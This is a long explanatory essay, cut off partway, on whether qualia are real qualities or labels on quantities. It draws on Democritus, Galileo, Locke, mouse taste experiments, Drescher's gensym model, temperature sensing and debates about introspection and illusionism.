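# Whether qualia are real qualities or only quantities with labels

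## What is being asked when people ask whether qualia are real qualities?

Qualia (singular "quale", pronounced "kwol-ay") are what it is like to have particular experiences. Running a finger over sandpaper feels different from having a sharp pain in that finger. A note on a piano sounds different from the same note on a tuba, even to a listener who cannot name either instrument.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what sort of thing these felt characters are. Physics describes the world in quantities, such as mass and charge, and in relations, such as distance. The hurt of a burn seems to be a quality rather than an amount of something or a relation between things. Some philosophers conclude that nature contains felt qualities as well as quantities. Others reply that there are only quantities and relations, and that "pain", "pleasure" and "red" are labels for them.

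### Modest and strong uses of the word

Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, distinguishes four uses of the term. In the broadest, qualia are the aspects of mental life that a person can notice by attending to how an experience feels, and Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that qualia exist in that sense. C. I. Lewis, who introduced the modern term in 1929 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, used it more narrowly for properties of sense-data, the inner pictures that some philosophers of the time thought people were aware of whenever they saw anything. A use common today doesn't assume sense-data, but still treats qualia as intrinsic features of an experience that represent nothing and alone determine how the experience feels.

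Mainly critics use the word "qualia" in its strongest sense. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, took qualia to be intrinsic, private, non-physical and impossible to describe, and held that, so defined, a person could not be wrong about their own. He then argued that nothing has all these properties.

Some of the apparent disagreement over whether qualia exist comes from these different meanings of the term. A person who rejects qualia as Dennett defines them can still agree that coffee smells different from petrol, though illusionists go further and hold that experiences only seem to have felt qualities. The modest use of the term suits the question better because it identifies what is in dispute without assuming what its nature is.

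### Quality, quantity and structure

A quality is a property that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The smell of coffee is an example, because it remains the smell of coffee whether it is faint or strong. A quantity is a property that comes in ordered degrees, and each degree is a magnitude. Mass is a quantity, and 5 kg is one of its magnitudes, more than 4 kg and half of 10 kg.

Structure is the pattern of relations among a set of items, described without saying what the items are in themselves. A singer who moves a tune into a higher key changes every note but keeps the structure, because the steps between notes stay the same size. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its relations to other things. A suitcase's mass is intrinsic, at least as people ordinarily think of mass. Being the heaviest suitcase on the belt is not intrinsic, because a suitcase stops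 being the heaviest when a heavier one arrives.

"Intrinsic" and "qualitative" are different ideas. A mass of 5 kg is both intrinsic and a quantity, so showing that the smell of coffee is intrinsic does not show that it is anything other than a quantity. Smells have both a strength and a character. Few people would deny that strength is a matter of degree, so the dispute is about whether the difference in character between the smells of coffee and petrol consists entirely of a large set of magnitudes and relations or involves something further.

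Quantities come in different kinds. Five kilograms and five seconds share a number but are amounts of different things, and anyone who believes only in quantities and relations must explain that difference without reintroducing qualities. One explanation defines mass by its relations, as whatever resists acceleration and attracts other masses.

### How the question arose

Democritus of Abdera, born about 460 BCE, held that the world consists of atoms, solid and indivisible particles that move in a void and have shape and size but no colour or taste. His most famous surviving sentence, in the translation printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democritus*, begins "by convention sweet and by convention bitter", continues with hot, cold and colour, and ends "but in reality atoms and void".

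Democritus traced each taste to the atoms at work on the tongue, as Rudolph (2025) explains in *The Atomists*. He thought an acrid taste, for example, came from thin, jagged atoms that slip about quickly and make the mouth pucker. His word "convention" therefore does not mean that people had agreed to find honey sweet. One of his reasons for denying that honey itself is sweet was that perceivers disagree. Honey tastes bitter to some people when they are ill, and he argued that if it is no more sweet than bitter, then in reality it is neither.

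It is harder to say what Democritus put in place of sweetness. On one reading, sweetness is an arrangement of atoms; on another, which Rudolph finds more convincing, it does not exist. Pasnau (2007), in *Democritus and Secondary Qualities*, prefers to treat it as a state of the perceiver's senses, while admitting that the evidence is thin. Part of that evidence is a report by the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus that for Democritus "sweet", "white" and the rest are "names for our states", an early idea similar to the label view.

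Democritus also saw a problem with his own view. In a fragment that the physician Galen preserved, he has the senses reply to the mind, beginning "Wretched mind, you get your evidence from us" (as translated in *Democritus and the Poetics of (N)othing*). They accuse the mind of overthrowing them and warn, "That overthrow is your downfall." Nobody in Democritus's day had seen an atom, and the whole case for atoms rested on how things look, taste and feel. A theory on which looks and tastes are nothing therefore undermines its own evidence.

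The retort works well against anyone who holds that sensory appearances do not exist, but it is much weaker against the label view. A fuel gauge gives good evidence about how much petrol is in the tank, although the position of its needle is nothing like petrol. Labels could be evidence about atoms in the same way, provided that they vary with what the atoms do.

Two thousand years later, Galileo Galilei drew the distinction in the form that modern science inherited. In *The Assayer* (1623), while discussing the idea that motion causes heat, he gives what Martha Bolton takes to be the first known argument for sorting the qualities of bodies into two classes (*Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). He finds that he cannot conceive of a body without shape, size, place, motion or rest, and number, but can conceive of one without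 colour, taste, sound or smell. He infers that these last four are "mere names" as far as the body is concerned, and that they reside in the creatures that perceive them and would disappear if those creatures did.

Galileo illustrates this with a feather. It moves and touches the skin in the same way wherever it brushes the body, but it tickles almost unbearably on the upper lip and is hardly noticed elsewhere. Nobody supposes that the feather contains some tickling in addition to its motion, and Galileo thinks that tastes, odours and colours are no more in bodies than the tickle is in the feather. He says the same of heat. Fire, in his view, is a swarm of tiny particles, and warmth is how their passage through the body feels, pleasant or unpleasant depending on their number and speed.

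The tickle example is better than the inference Galileo draws from it. People already place tickles in themselves, whereas red looks to be on the surface of the rose, and Galileo gets from tickles to colours only by analogy. His ability to think of a body without colour doesn't show that bodies have none. The division owed its authority more to the physics that went with it than to these arguments. For instance, Galileo explained high notes by frequent waves in the air and low notes by sparse ones, without needing a special quality of sonority in the air.

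John Locke gave the division its best-known form in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Primary qualities, such as size, shape and motion, belong to bodies whether or not anyone perceives them, and our ideas of them resemble them. Secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, are powers of bodies to produce sensations in us through their primary qualities. According to Locke, a piece of red porphyry has no colour in the dark. It keeps only an arrangement of particles that can produce the sensation of red in us when light strikes it, and nothing in that arrangement resembles the red we see. His vocabulary can confuse a modern reader, because most of his primary qualities are quantities, or at least things that geometry and measurement can describe.

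None of this got rid of the qualities that Democritus and Galileo had said matter lacks. Galileo moved them out of the feather and the fire and into the perceiver, where they still had to be explained. The philosopher Joseph Levine argued in 1983, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that once we understand how the motion of molecules does everything we expect of heat, there is nothing more to understand. That explanation can be complete because it leaves out the feeling of warmth, which belongs to the perceiver. If a scientist identifies pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres, the explanation can't leave out the feeling in the same way, because the perceiver's feeling is what has to be explained. The scientist still has to say why the firing feels like this, or like anything.

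René Descartes, Galileo's younger contemporary, could locate the tickle of a feather in an immaterial mind. Someone who thinks that people are made of the same matter as feathers cannot, and the argument that the tickle is not in the feather may also imply that it is not in the skin or the nerves. The contemporary philosophers Philip Goff and Bernardo Kastrup both start from this removal of qualities from matter when they argue about where qualities belong in nature.

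### Three separate questions

Discussions of qualia often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Do experiences differ in how they feel? Almost everybody says yes, and it takes only a piano and a tuba to see why.

People who ask whether qualia are real qualities are asking whether the felt differences between experiences are more than differences of amount and relation. The contrast between the sounds of a piano and a tuba does not settle this, because differences of amount can be felt too. A loud tone and a soft one feel different, though they may differ only in intensity. Some differences that seem to be differences of kind may also turn out, on analysis, to be differences of amount or relation.

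Whether qualia are more than amounts and relations is a separate question from whether they are non-physical, but Frank Jackson's story of Mary, published in 1982, has led many readers to treat the two as one. Mary is a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room, then walks out and sees a red rose. She seems to discover something. One explanation is that she had known only the causes and effects of colour experiences and their similarities to one another, not their qualities. If so, the qualities look non-physical, since she already had all the physical facts. But Tye also sets out a reply on which Mary comes to think in a new way about a physical quality she already knew under another description. On that reply, the quality is both real and physical.

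Feelings could also, without contradiction, be non-physical and still be quantities, as they would be in an immaterial soul whose states differed only in intensity.

### The positions

Quality realism is the view that felt qualities exist and that there is more to them than quantities and relations. The strongest short argument for it starts from what someone who has smelled coffee knows. A list could record how intense the smell was, which other smells it resembled and by how much, what caused it and what the person did next, but even an endlessly long list would leave out the smell itself. The realist can add that relations need things to relate, and that we experience some of those things.

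On the label view, only quantities and relations exist, and so-called qualities are labels on them. The best short argument for this view is that an animal that must pull away from fire and go back to food needs labels to tell its inner states apart. Any labels will work if they are distinct and stay the same over time, much as a cloakroom can use any set of tickets. A creature with access to the labels but not to the quantities behind them would find its own states simple and hard to describe, and would probably call them qualities. If this explains everything that people believe and say about their qualia, there is nothing left for real qualities to explain. Much depends on whether the labels are words or signals inside the brain.

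On an intermediate view, a quality can be real and also be identical with a structure. Water is still real even though chemists found that it is H₂O. The look of red might likewise be a place in the pattern of relations among experiences, or a state defined by its causes and effects. Someone who holds this view agrees with the quality realist that the look exists, and with the label theorist that nature contains only quantities and relations.

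The middle position disagrees with the label view about whether the look of red is arbitrary. A label could have been a different sign while everything else stayed the same, but if the look of red is a structure, the same structure would always bring the same look. This makes the middle position easier to test than it first appears, because two creatures whose experiences stood in all the same relations but felt different would refute it.

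## What would it mean for a quality to be a label on a quantity?

The simplest version of the label view treats "red" and "pain" as labels like "gale". Forecasters call a wind a gale when its average speed reaches 34 knots and a severe gale when it reaches 41. Nothing new happens to the air at 34 knots. The wind's speed is a fact about the weather, but the word and its threshold are conventions that could have been different. Someone who knows the speed and the rule for using the word knows whether a gale is blowing.

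Other versions of the view place the label below language, in a nerve fibre or in a symbol that the brain generates and uses internally. The versions differ in what is arbitrary about the label and in how much they can explain.

### Words for stretches of a scale

In the early nineteenth century, the British naval officer Francis Beaufort graded winds by how much sail a warship could carry in them. Forecasters still use his scale, but the ranges in knots came later. "Gale" was at first a label for the wind's effect on a ship, and colour words are closer to Beaufort's original scale than to the modern one.

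Lights that differ physically but look the same colour are called metamers. Light with a single wavelength of about 580 nanometres (billionths of a metre) looks yellow, but so does a suitable mixture of red and green light with nothing in it near 580 nanometres. A phone screen shows a yellow lemon this way, since its pixels emit only red, green and blue light. Because such different lights can all look yellow, "yellow" cannot be just a name for a range of wavelengths.

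Metamers exist because of how the eye responds to light. The retina has three kinds of cone, which are cells most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. How strongly a cone responds depends on how much light its pigment absorbs, and light of every wavelength has the same effect once the pigment has absorbed it. A single cone therefore responds identically to a dim light at its best wavelength and a brighter light at a worse one. If P(λ) is the amount of light at each wavelength λ, and l(λ) is the sensitivity of the long-wave cones, their response is

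L = ∫ P(λ) l(λ) dλ

and the medium and short responses, M and S, have the same form. In the same surroundings, two lights look alike when they produce the same L, M and S, however different their spectra are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pure yellow light produces responses of 100 in the long-wave cones, 60 in the medium and 0 in the short. A green light produces 50, 55 and 0, and a red light produces 50, 5 and 0. When the green and the red fall on the same spot, the responses add up to 100, 60 and 0, so nothing later in the visual system could distinguish the mixture from the yellow.

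Some people have an unusual pigment in one kind of cone, and they reject color matches that look perfect to everyone else. Democritus similarly observed that honey tastes bitter to the sick, but the disagreement about color has a known cause in the cones. A label for yellow therefore has to attach to the responses of the three kinds of cone, or to something further along in the visual system. The color brown suggests that it attaches further along, because a patch that looks orange in dark surroundings can look brown against a bright background while sending the same light to the eye.

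Colour words are conventional. Russian has two basic words for blue, one for light and one for dark, where English has one, and the boundaries could have fallen elsewhere in either language. But renaming the sky does not change how it looks, and a child who hasn't learned any colour words can still tell a red ball from a green one. A label view about words alone is therefore true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because quality realists don't claim that the look of red is a word.

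### Labelled lines in nerves

Pressing gently on the side of a closed eye makes a person see a patch of light, although no light has entered. The German physiologist Johannes Müller collected cases like this in the 1820s and 1830s. An electric current produces a flash when it acts on the eye, a sound when it acts on the ear and a taste when it acts on the tongue. Müller concluded that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active, not on what stimulated it. He could not say whether the difference came from the nerve itself or from the part of the brain it leads to.

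Almost a century later, Edgar Adrian in Cambridge recorded the activity of single sensory nerve fibres. He found that each fibre sends brief electrical impulses of nearly constant size, and that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. The impulses in fibres from different sense organs look much alike. Müller's and Adrian's work led to the view that the rate of impulses determines how strong a sensation is, and which fibre is active determines what kind of sensation it is. Neuroscientists call a fibre that works this way a labelled line.

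The row of bells in the kitchen of an old country house worked on the same principle. Every wire carried the same sort of tug, so a servant could tell whether the call came from the library or the bedroom only by which bell moved. A brain has no servant to look at the bells, so the label on a nerve fibre must consist in what the fibre connects to. Another fibre would serve just as well if it ran from the same receptors to the same destination, so the choice of fibre is arbitrary but its connections are not.

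Taste is a good test case because sweet and bitter produce opposite behaviour. The physiologist Sue Kinnamon describes two rival theories in *Taste Perception* (2004). In the labelled-line theory, sweet-sensitive cells connect to sweet-sensitive fibres, and stimulating that pathway alone should produce the right behaviour. In the cross-fibre theory, each cell responds to several tastes, and the pattern of activity across many cells distinguishes them.

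In 2003 Grace Zhao, Charles Zuker and colleagues tested the first theory by changing which chemicals could activate the sweet cells of mice. They gave these cells a modified opioid receptor that responds to a synthetic opiate, which ordinary mice cannot taste. The engineered mice were strongly attracted to the opiate. Zuker explained in a release from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (2003) that using a foreign receptor let the researchers be sure they were following the behaviour of a single taste circuit, because a natural receptor might also set off other circuits.

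Mueller and colleagues (2005), working with Zuker, then used a receptor for bitter chemicals. Mice with the receptor in their sweet cells became strongly attracted to the bitter chemicals that activate it, while mice with it in their bitter cells avoided them. Even a receptor foreign to the taste system produced avoidance when the team placed it in bitter cells. The mouse's response therefore depended on which cells were activated, not on the chemical or the receptor, as the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (2021) concludes from the two sets of experiments.

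In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015) stimulated the taste cortex of mice directly, bypassing the tongue. Sweet and bitter tastes activate two fields of this cortex, about two millimetres apart. The team used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the neurons of one field or the other, so that a laser could make them fire. The mice could move between two chambers, and the laser came on in only one. Mice with the protein in the sweet field came to prefer that chamber, while mice with it in the bitter field came to avoid it. Switching the laser to the other chamber reversed the preference.

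The effects on drinking were stronger. Thirsty mice that were licking plain water almost stopped when the laser activated the bitter field, and under strong stimulation some gagged and tried to clean their mouths, though the water was not bitter. With the sweet field, the team used mice that had already drunk and had little interest in water. The laser came on only when a mouse licked the spout, and these mice licked eagerly. The experiment also worked in mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter because they lacked a protein needed to do so, so their responses could not have been learned from past meals.

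These results could still mean that the laser only made the mice like or dislike something, without producing anything specific to sweetness. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained thirsty mice to keep licking after a bitter or slightly salty drop and to stop after a sweet one. Mice like weak salt and dislike bitter, so a mouse that went only by liking would have failed. After training, the team gave the mice the salty drop while the laser activated the sweet field, and the mice stopped licking, as they did for real sweetness. The mice treated the state produced by the laser as sweet, even though the task required them to respond to sweetness in the opposite way to what they would naturally do. In 2018, Wang and colleagues went further in separating a taste from its appeal.

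Silencing a field impaired recognition of the corresponding taste. When a drug blocked activity in the bitter field, mice could no longer identify bitter reliably, but they recognised sweet as well as before. They could identify bitter reliably again once the drug had washed out.

These experiments are good evidence that the place of activity in a mouse's taste system determines how the mouse responds to a taste and which tastes it treats as the same. They measure licks, gagging and time spent in a chamber, not feelings. When Peng and colleagues write of percepts, they are inferring experience from behaviour. That inference is reasonable, but it does not favour the label view over quality realism, because a realist who holds that activity in the sweet field gives rise to a real quality of sweetness would predict the same licks. Müller's flashes of light come closer to experience, because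 people can describe what they see, but they too show only that the kind of feeling corresponds to which line is active.

Researchers also dispute how far taste uses labelled lines. *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers* (2009) points out that experiments on receptor cells do not settle how the nerves carry the information. The review *Neuroscience of taste* (2024) argues that the nerves are labelled too. It cites work by Lee and colleagues, who engineered mice in which sweet fibres connected to bitter cells and bitter fibres to sweet cells. According to the review, these mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. By contrast, *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength* (2015) found that nerve cells which respond to one taste at low concentrations respond to several at high ones, even though animals get better at distinguishing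 tastes as concentration rises. It concludes that most of the evidence favours a code based on some pattern of activity, either across cells or over time.

Whether sweetness is a single line or a pattern across many nerve fibres matters to the label view. If it is a single line, its label is arbitrary, and swapping two lines along with everything they connect to would change nothing else. If it is a pattern, the label is itself a set of magnitudes. Patterns can overlap more or less, which orders tastes by similarity, so the label is no longer completely arbitrary. Firing rates then help to determine the kind of taste as well as its intensity, so kind and intensity can't be neatly divided between line and rate.

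### Symbols that a program can only compare

Labelled lines might explain what distinguishes one feeling from another in the brain, but they don't explain why people find feelings so hard to describe. In *Good and Real*, the artificial intelligence researcher Gary Drescher (2006) offers an explanation from programming. In the language Lisp, a program can create a new symbol, called a gensym (short for "generated symbol"), that differs from every other symbol. Drescher writes that a gensym has "no parts or properties, as far as the Lisp program can discern" apart from its identity. He suggests that qualia may work in a similar way.

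Suppose a program sorts fruit. A camera produces thousands of numbers for each item, and a hidden routine groups the items by those numbers. The routine passes the main program one gensym for each group, such as G1 for the look of strawberries and G2 for the look of limes, but none of the numbers. The main program can only store these symbols, attach actions to them ("put G1 in the left-hand tray") and test whether two of them are the same.

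On Monday a strawberry arrives and the main program receives G1. On Tuesday a lime arrives, the program receives G2, and the test returns "different". On Wednesday another strawberry arrives, the program receives G1 again, and the test against Monday's symbol returns "same". The program can now correctly answer whether Wednesday's fruit looked like Monday's. But if someone asks what the strawberry look consists in, it can report only that Wednesday's look was the same as Monday's and different from Tuesday's.

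People who try to say what red looks like are in much the same position, and often resort to pointing at something red. The strawberry look would also seem simple, because G1 has no parts for the main program to list, even though thousands of numbers went into producing it. It would be private in one respect, because a second copy of the program on another computer generates its own symbols, and no test compares one program's symbols with the other's. The two programs could give the same answers about which fruits match, and there would still be no way to find out whether strawberries "look the same" to both.

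Real gensyms have printed names, such as G1, which an ordinary Lisp program can look up, so the analogy requires a program without that function. The analogy also changes what it means for qualia to be private. Philosophers have usually attributed the difficulty of describing qualia to a person's special access to their own mind. *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) reports that Drescher attributes it to a lack of access. The details of how the brain works out a sensation never reach the part that reports on it, but an outside observer could in principle discover them, as an engineer could inspect the hidden routine. So the gensym model explains why I cannot describe my red, but it contradicts the traditional idea of qualia by allowing that other people could in principle know my red.

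Gensyms alone can't capture how colours look, because two gensyms can only be the same or different, whereas orange looks closer to red than to blue. The notes describe an extension in which the hidden process also passes on comparisons of brightness and hue. In the fruit program, the main program would then receive a distance between each pair of symbols, perhaps 2 between red and orange and 7 between orange and blue, while everything else about them stayed hidden. The notes suggest that sounds, tastes and pain might work the same way.

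The extension makes the model more believable but also changes it. Each similarity that the main program can detect constrains the symbols, leaving fewer ways to swap them unnoticed. With enough of these constraints, the label view would turn into the intermediate view, in which the look of red is a position in a pattern of similarities rather than an arbitrary mark.

Quality realists have a more basic complaint, which is that Lisp programs have used gensyms for decades and hardly anyone thinks those programs see red. Drescher doesn't think so either. In his account, a gensym contributes to experience only as part of a larger system. That system includes what he calls the Cartesian Camcorder, a memory that records mental events and replays them to other parts of the mind. He thinks consciousness of an event consists in this replaying. But according to the notes, his intuitions about which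 processes produce experience are "pre-theoretical", and he worries that the relevant sciences may not be advanced enough for a compelling model. The gensym proposal is a possible design, and nobody has yet found its counterpart in a brain.

A realist can object that, on this account, someone who sees blue is really in a colourless state with a "blue" tag on it, and so only thinks that they see blue. Defenders of the model answer that this confuses the internal label with the word. In their view, a system sees blue when its own processes classify the light in this way and it has no access to how they do it, so there is no earlier colourless experience to tag. This answer removes the confusion but leaves the disagreement largely unresolved. The model explains why a system would insist that its blue is simple and impossible to describe, but a realist who thinks that the blue itself also exists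 will say that the model has still not explained the colour.

### Letters in an equation

A 2026 proposal compares qualia to the letters in an equation. In E = mc², the letter E stands for energy, but its shape owes more to the history of writing than to physics, and other letters could replace it without changing the physics. According to the proposal, the mind similarly borrows qualia to use as internal variables. It cannot use a wavelength itself as its symbol for red things, so it uses the felt red.

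This proposal resembles the gensym model but treats the labels differently. A gensym has no character beyond being different from other gensyms, so a full description of what a program does with G1 leaves nothing out about G1 itself. A letter has a shape whether or not anyone uses it in an equation. If qualia resemble letters, only their assignment is arbitrary, and felt red has a nature of its own that does not come from its use in marking strawberries. Two people might use different felt colours for the same light and never find out. The proposal is therefore a form of quality realism, although it uses the vocabulary of labels. It does not claim to explain what qualia are or where they come from.

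Letters differ from gensyms in having a shape, and this is where the comparison is weak. A letter's shape makes a difference to physicists because they see it, and how a shape looks to someone is the kind of experience the proposal is supposed to explain. If the felt red is a letter in the mind, either something in the mind has to be aware of its shape, which raises the original question again, or the brain merely responds to it as different from other letters. In the second case, the shape makes no difference and a gensym would do just as well.

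### Whether pain is an arbitrary mark

One label can replace another without loss, provided that everyone uses the same code. French speakers use "douleur" for what English speakers call "pain", and neither word itself hurts. A doctor could record tissue damage with a red dot or a number, and no patient would be worse off for the choice. Every version of the label view draws on cases like these. The hurt of a burn does not seem replaceable in this way. It seems well suited to its job because it is awful, which gives a creature that feels it a reason to get away from the fire.

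Label theorists can reply that the label is arbitrary but its connections are not. A symbol for damage has to trigger withdrawal, hold attention and make the creature avoid the same place next time, and any symbol with those effects would do. The mice studied by Peng and colleagues partly fit this reply, since activity in the bitter field made them stop licking even if they had never tasted anything bitter. Their aversion came from how their brains had developed, not from learning what the signal stood for.

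Drescher goes further, according to Open Philanthropy. He suggests that people are built to avoid certain sensations, notice their own tendency to do so and mistake it for a badness in the sensation. Philosophers more commonly say that people avoid pain because they recognise that it is bad in itself. He cites pain asymbolia as possible evidence. Patients with this rare condition apparently receive normal pain signals but show no drive to escape what causes them. He reads it as a break in the usual link between the sensation and avoidance. If he is right, the sensation can occur without the urgency that makes it seem so well suited to its function.

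This reply reverses the order in which most people would explain their own behaviour. Someone who touches a hot stove may pull their hand away before feeling anything, and Drescher's account fits such reflexes well. But a person who lies awake with toothache and then calls a dentist seems to act because of how the tooth feels. On Drescher's account, the tooth seems bad in itself because the person has a built-in tendency to do things like calling the dentist.

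## Does the felt contrast between pain and pleasure show that qualities exist?

Toothache feels different from the taste of a ripe peach, and a person can notice this without knowing anything about nerves. Quality realists can build an argument on that observation:

1. People who attend to pain and pleasure notice that they differ.
2. The difference is unlike the difference between a mild pain and a severe one.
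3. Things that differed only in amount could not differ in that way.
4. So at least some qualities exist.

Parts of this argument are familiar. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, quotes the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who defines qualia as the features of sense experiences "in virtue of having which they resemble and differ from each other". By that definition, anyone who notices a felt contrast has noticed qualia. Tom Clark, in *Are Feels Real?*, infers qualities from feelings because he thinks it is a contradiction to say that pain feels a certain way but has no qualitative character.

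### What the argument needs

Premise 1 requires only that introspection correctly tells a person that pain and pleasure feel different, even if the person can't say how. The comparison doesn't have to rely on memory, since someone can enjoy a song while a tooth aches. Brain research depends on the same ability. A scientist can call a brain circuit a pain circuit only because people already tell pain apart from other feelings. If the circuit had become active whenever people smelled roses and said they enjoyed them, she would have given it a different name.

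Premise 2 asks for more, because a person now has to notice what sort of difference it is. A dentist's drill can turn a mild pain into a severe one by adding more of the same, and adding still more never turns it into the enjoyment of a peach. (Pain and pleasure might still lie on one scale with a neutral point between them, which is a separate question.)

Nobody can check premise 3 by introspection, because it is a general claim about what differences of amount can do. It is also too narrow. A waltz and a march played on the same drum at the same speed differ only in how the strong and weak beats alternate, yet any listener would call them different kinds of rhythm. Someone who believes only in quantities and relations can say that pain and pleasure are different patterns in the same sense. To rule this out, the realist would have to strengthen premise 3 to claim that no pattern of amounts,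 however complicated, could produce the contrast, which is very close to what the realist set out to prove.

"Qualities exist" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means only that pain and pleasure really differ. The felt contrast is excellent evidence for that, but label theorists also accept that they differ.

To show that each feeling has an intrinsic quality, a realist also has to rule out the possibility that pain and pleasure differ only in their relations to other things. Dennett compares experiences to money. The value of a ten-dollar bill depends on other people being willing to accept it, even though the bill can seem to have a value of its own. He asks why the property that distinguishes one experience from another should not also depend on relations, such as how the person is disposed to react.

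The conclusion that feelings are non-physical requires a further premise about what physics can describe. Clifton provides one in *An empirical case against materialism*, arguing that felt qualities, at least on present knowledge, completely resist the abstract, formal description that physical phenomena always allow to some degree. He infers that felt qualities are probably not physical. A person could reject that inference and still be certain that toothache differs from the taste of a peach.

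### Warmth and cold

Temperature is a useful test of premise 3 because people can both feel it and measure it. John Locke pointed out in 1690 that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a minute, then puts both into a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

Warmth and cold satisfy the first two premises about as well as pain and pleasure do. They feel like opposites, and the difference between them is unlike the difference between warm and hot. If the bather applied premise 3 to the water, she would wrongly conclude that hot and cold water contain different qualities. A thermometer in the basin gives a single reading, and hot water differs from cold only in how energetically its molecules move.

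Premise 3 is therefore false of the things people sense. A realist can reply that the argument is about how the water feels rather than the water itself, and that the two feelings may differ in quality even if their causes differ only in amount. Galileo likewise placed the feather's tickle in the perceiver rather than in the feather.

Locke thought the feelings of heat and cold might also be a matter of quantity. He suggested that we feel heat when something speeds up the tiny particles of our bodies, and cold when it slows them down. Lukewarm water would slow the particles in the hot hand and speed up those in the cold hand. A single quantity, the speed of the particles, would then be enough to explain two feelings that seem like opposites.

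Physiologists have since found that the skin works somewhat differently. In the 1880s, Magnus Blix in Sweden and Alfred Goldscheider in Germany found tiny spots on the skin that produce only a sensation of cold, and others that produce only warmth. Even a hot metal point can feel cold if it touches a cold spot. Biologists later identified receptor proteins behind such effects. One responds to both cooling and menthol, which is why mint feels cool at any temperature. Another responds to both painful heat and the chemical that makes chillies hot.

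So the nervous system splits a single scale between different detectors. The felt contrast corresponds to a real difference in the detectors, not in the water. In 2020, researchers in Berlin found that mice sense warmth through more than one group of nerve fibres, which counts against the idea of labelled lines, with one set of fibres for warmth and another for cold. Gentle warming of a paw made one group fire more and quietened another group that cooling normally activates. Mice without the receptor for cooling and menthol could not detect the warming at all. The signal for warmth therefore seems to be a pattern of amounts, with more firing in some fibres and less in others.

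None of this settles whether the feeling of warmth is anything more than that pattern. A realist can say that each pattern gives rise to its own quality. But the water example shows that things can seem to differ in kind when they don't, so the realist needs some reason to think that feelings which seem to differ in kind really do. The thermometer showed that the bather's hands were misleading about the water, but nobody has a similar instrument for checking introspection about the feeling.

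### How far introspection can be trusted

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has collected many reasons to doubt introspection. In one of his exercises, people think about something that still annoys them until they are sure they feel an emotion. He then asks whether the character of that emotion is as obvious to them as the page they are looking at. Many people can't say whether the annoyance is in the chest, in the head or nowhere in particular.

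The edges of vision are another example. If people stare straight ahead while a friend slowly brings a playing card in from one side, they can't tell its colour or suit until it is almost in front of them. Yet people tend to assume that they see a whole scene clearly. Introspection isn't obviously to blame for this mistake, since they start with a false assumption about vision and discover, partly by attending to the experience, that its edges are vague.

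These examples involve faint feelings or details that people rarely attend to, so they give little reason to doubt that a bad toothache differs from the pleasure of eating a peach. They give more reason to doubt premise 2, which depends on people being right about what sort of difference they notice.

Dennett describes a guitar experiment that shows how someone can wrongly judge an experience to be simple. If someone plucks the lowest string, the note may seem like one simple sound. If they then pluck it while touching it lightly at its midpoint, they hear a purer note an octave higher. When they pluck the open string again, they can hear that higher note within the original one. The higher note was also present the first time, and the mixture of such overtones made the sound recognisable as a guitar. A sound can therefore seem simple to a listener who is already responding to its parts.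 Pain and pleasure might likewise seem to be different simple qualities because introspection does not pick out their parts.

People who have thought about introspection for years still disagree about it. In *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, Rafael Harth (2023) sorts people who argue about consciousness into two camps according to what they think needs explaining. If a friend, John, says he has a headache, both camps agree that his claim is what needs explaining, since he might be lying to be left alone. They disagree about what needs explaining when the headache is their own.

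People in Camp 1 think they should treat their own claims about experience much as they treat John's. They accept that they know more about their headache than one sentence can convey, but they regard the headache they experience as the output of a model in the brain, and such outputs can be wrong. People in Camp 2 think the headache itself needs explaining, and that they can't be wrong that it exists. They add that any evidence against experience must come through experience, because even a scientist has to look at a screen to read a result. In Democritus's fragment, the senses give the mind much the same warning.

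Harth puts Dennett in Camp 1 and the philosopher David Chalmers in Camp 2. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that when he is absorbed in an orange sensation, something still needs explaining after science has explained how he tells things apart and acts. Harth mentions informal surveys by Chalmers in which roughly two-thirds of people sided with something like Camp 2, and estimates that attempts to convert the other side succeed "around 0% of the time".

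Harth bases this division on reading many online discussions, not on a controlled survey, but it explains why the argument from felt contrast seems decisive to some people and empty to others. People in Camp 2 take premise 1 as a fact about feelings, while people in Camp 1 take it as a fact about how people judge their feelings to differ. For Camp 1, a theory of how the brain produces that judgement would fully explain the premise.

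Some people say that they have ordinary sensations but find nothing in them that matches the word "qualia". Their experiences might differ from other people's, as those of people who cannot form mental images do. But it seems more likely that they have similar experiences and judge them differently, because philosophers sometimes change their minds about qualia without any change in how colours look to them.

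### Illusionism

Illusionists make a stronger claim than Camp 1 needs to. They hold that experiences only seem to have felt qualities, because the brain represents itself wrongly. Dennett's story about two coffee tasters helped lead to this view.

Chase and Sanborn both work for Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the coffee tasting the same. Six years ago both loved it, and now neither does. Chase says that the coffee tastes exactly as it always did but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with whatever analyses their signals. He says he would still love the old taste.

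Either man could be mistaken. Chase's experience might have changed so gradually that he never noticed. Sanborn might be misremembering the old taste, the way adults returning to their primary school are surprised by how small the desks are. Tests would help somewhat. If Chase couldn't match two cups of coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes apart, we would have little reason to trust his comparison across six years.

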